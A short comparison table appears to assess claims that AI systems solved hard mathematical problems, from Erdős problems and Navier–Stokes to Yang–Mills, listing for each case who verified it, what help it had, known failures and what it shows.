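| Case | Who checked it | Help and prior information | Known failures | What it shows about the wider domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra on 68 Erdős problems | Lean, for all five solutions; Bloom has written informal summaries | Papers up to 2022; no human guidance | 66 of 68 problems on the fixed budget; at least 178 attempts in all | Astra can solve a few hard open problems of this kind, but usually fails |
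| Ten results of August 2026 | Lean; no peer review when announced | Two results used recent ideas without proper citation | Not disclosed | Some successes, at an unknown rate |
| Navier–Stokes | Lean, for the theorem; the written proof differs | Steering by staff, a stored copy of the internet and a published strategy; use of unpublished work is in dispute | No other Millennium problem solved in the same effort | Very little beyond this problem |
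| 722 manuscripts | Lean, for about 42% of main results; three withdrawn and 14 revised | Mostly one agent and one prompt, according to OpenAI; prompts not published | Thousands of about 4,000 problems | Success in many fields, at a rate outsiders can't measure |
| Yang–Mills | Five physicists are considering it | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Nothing until others can read the proof |
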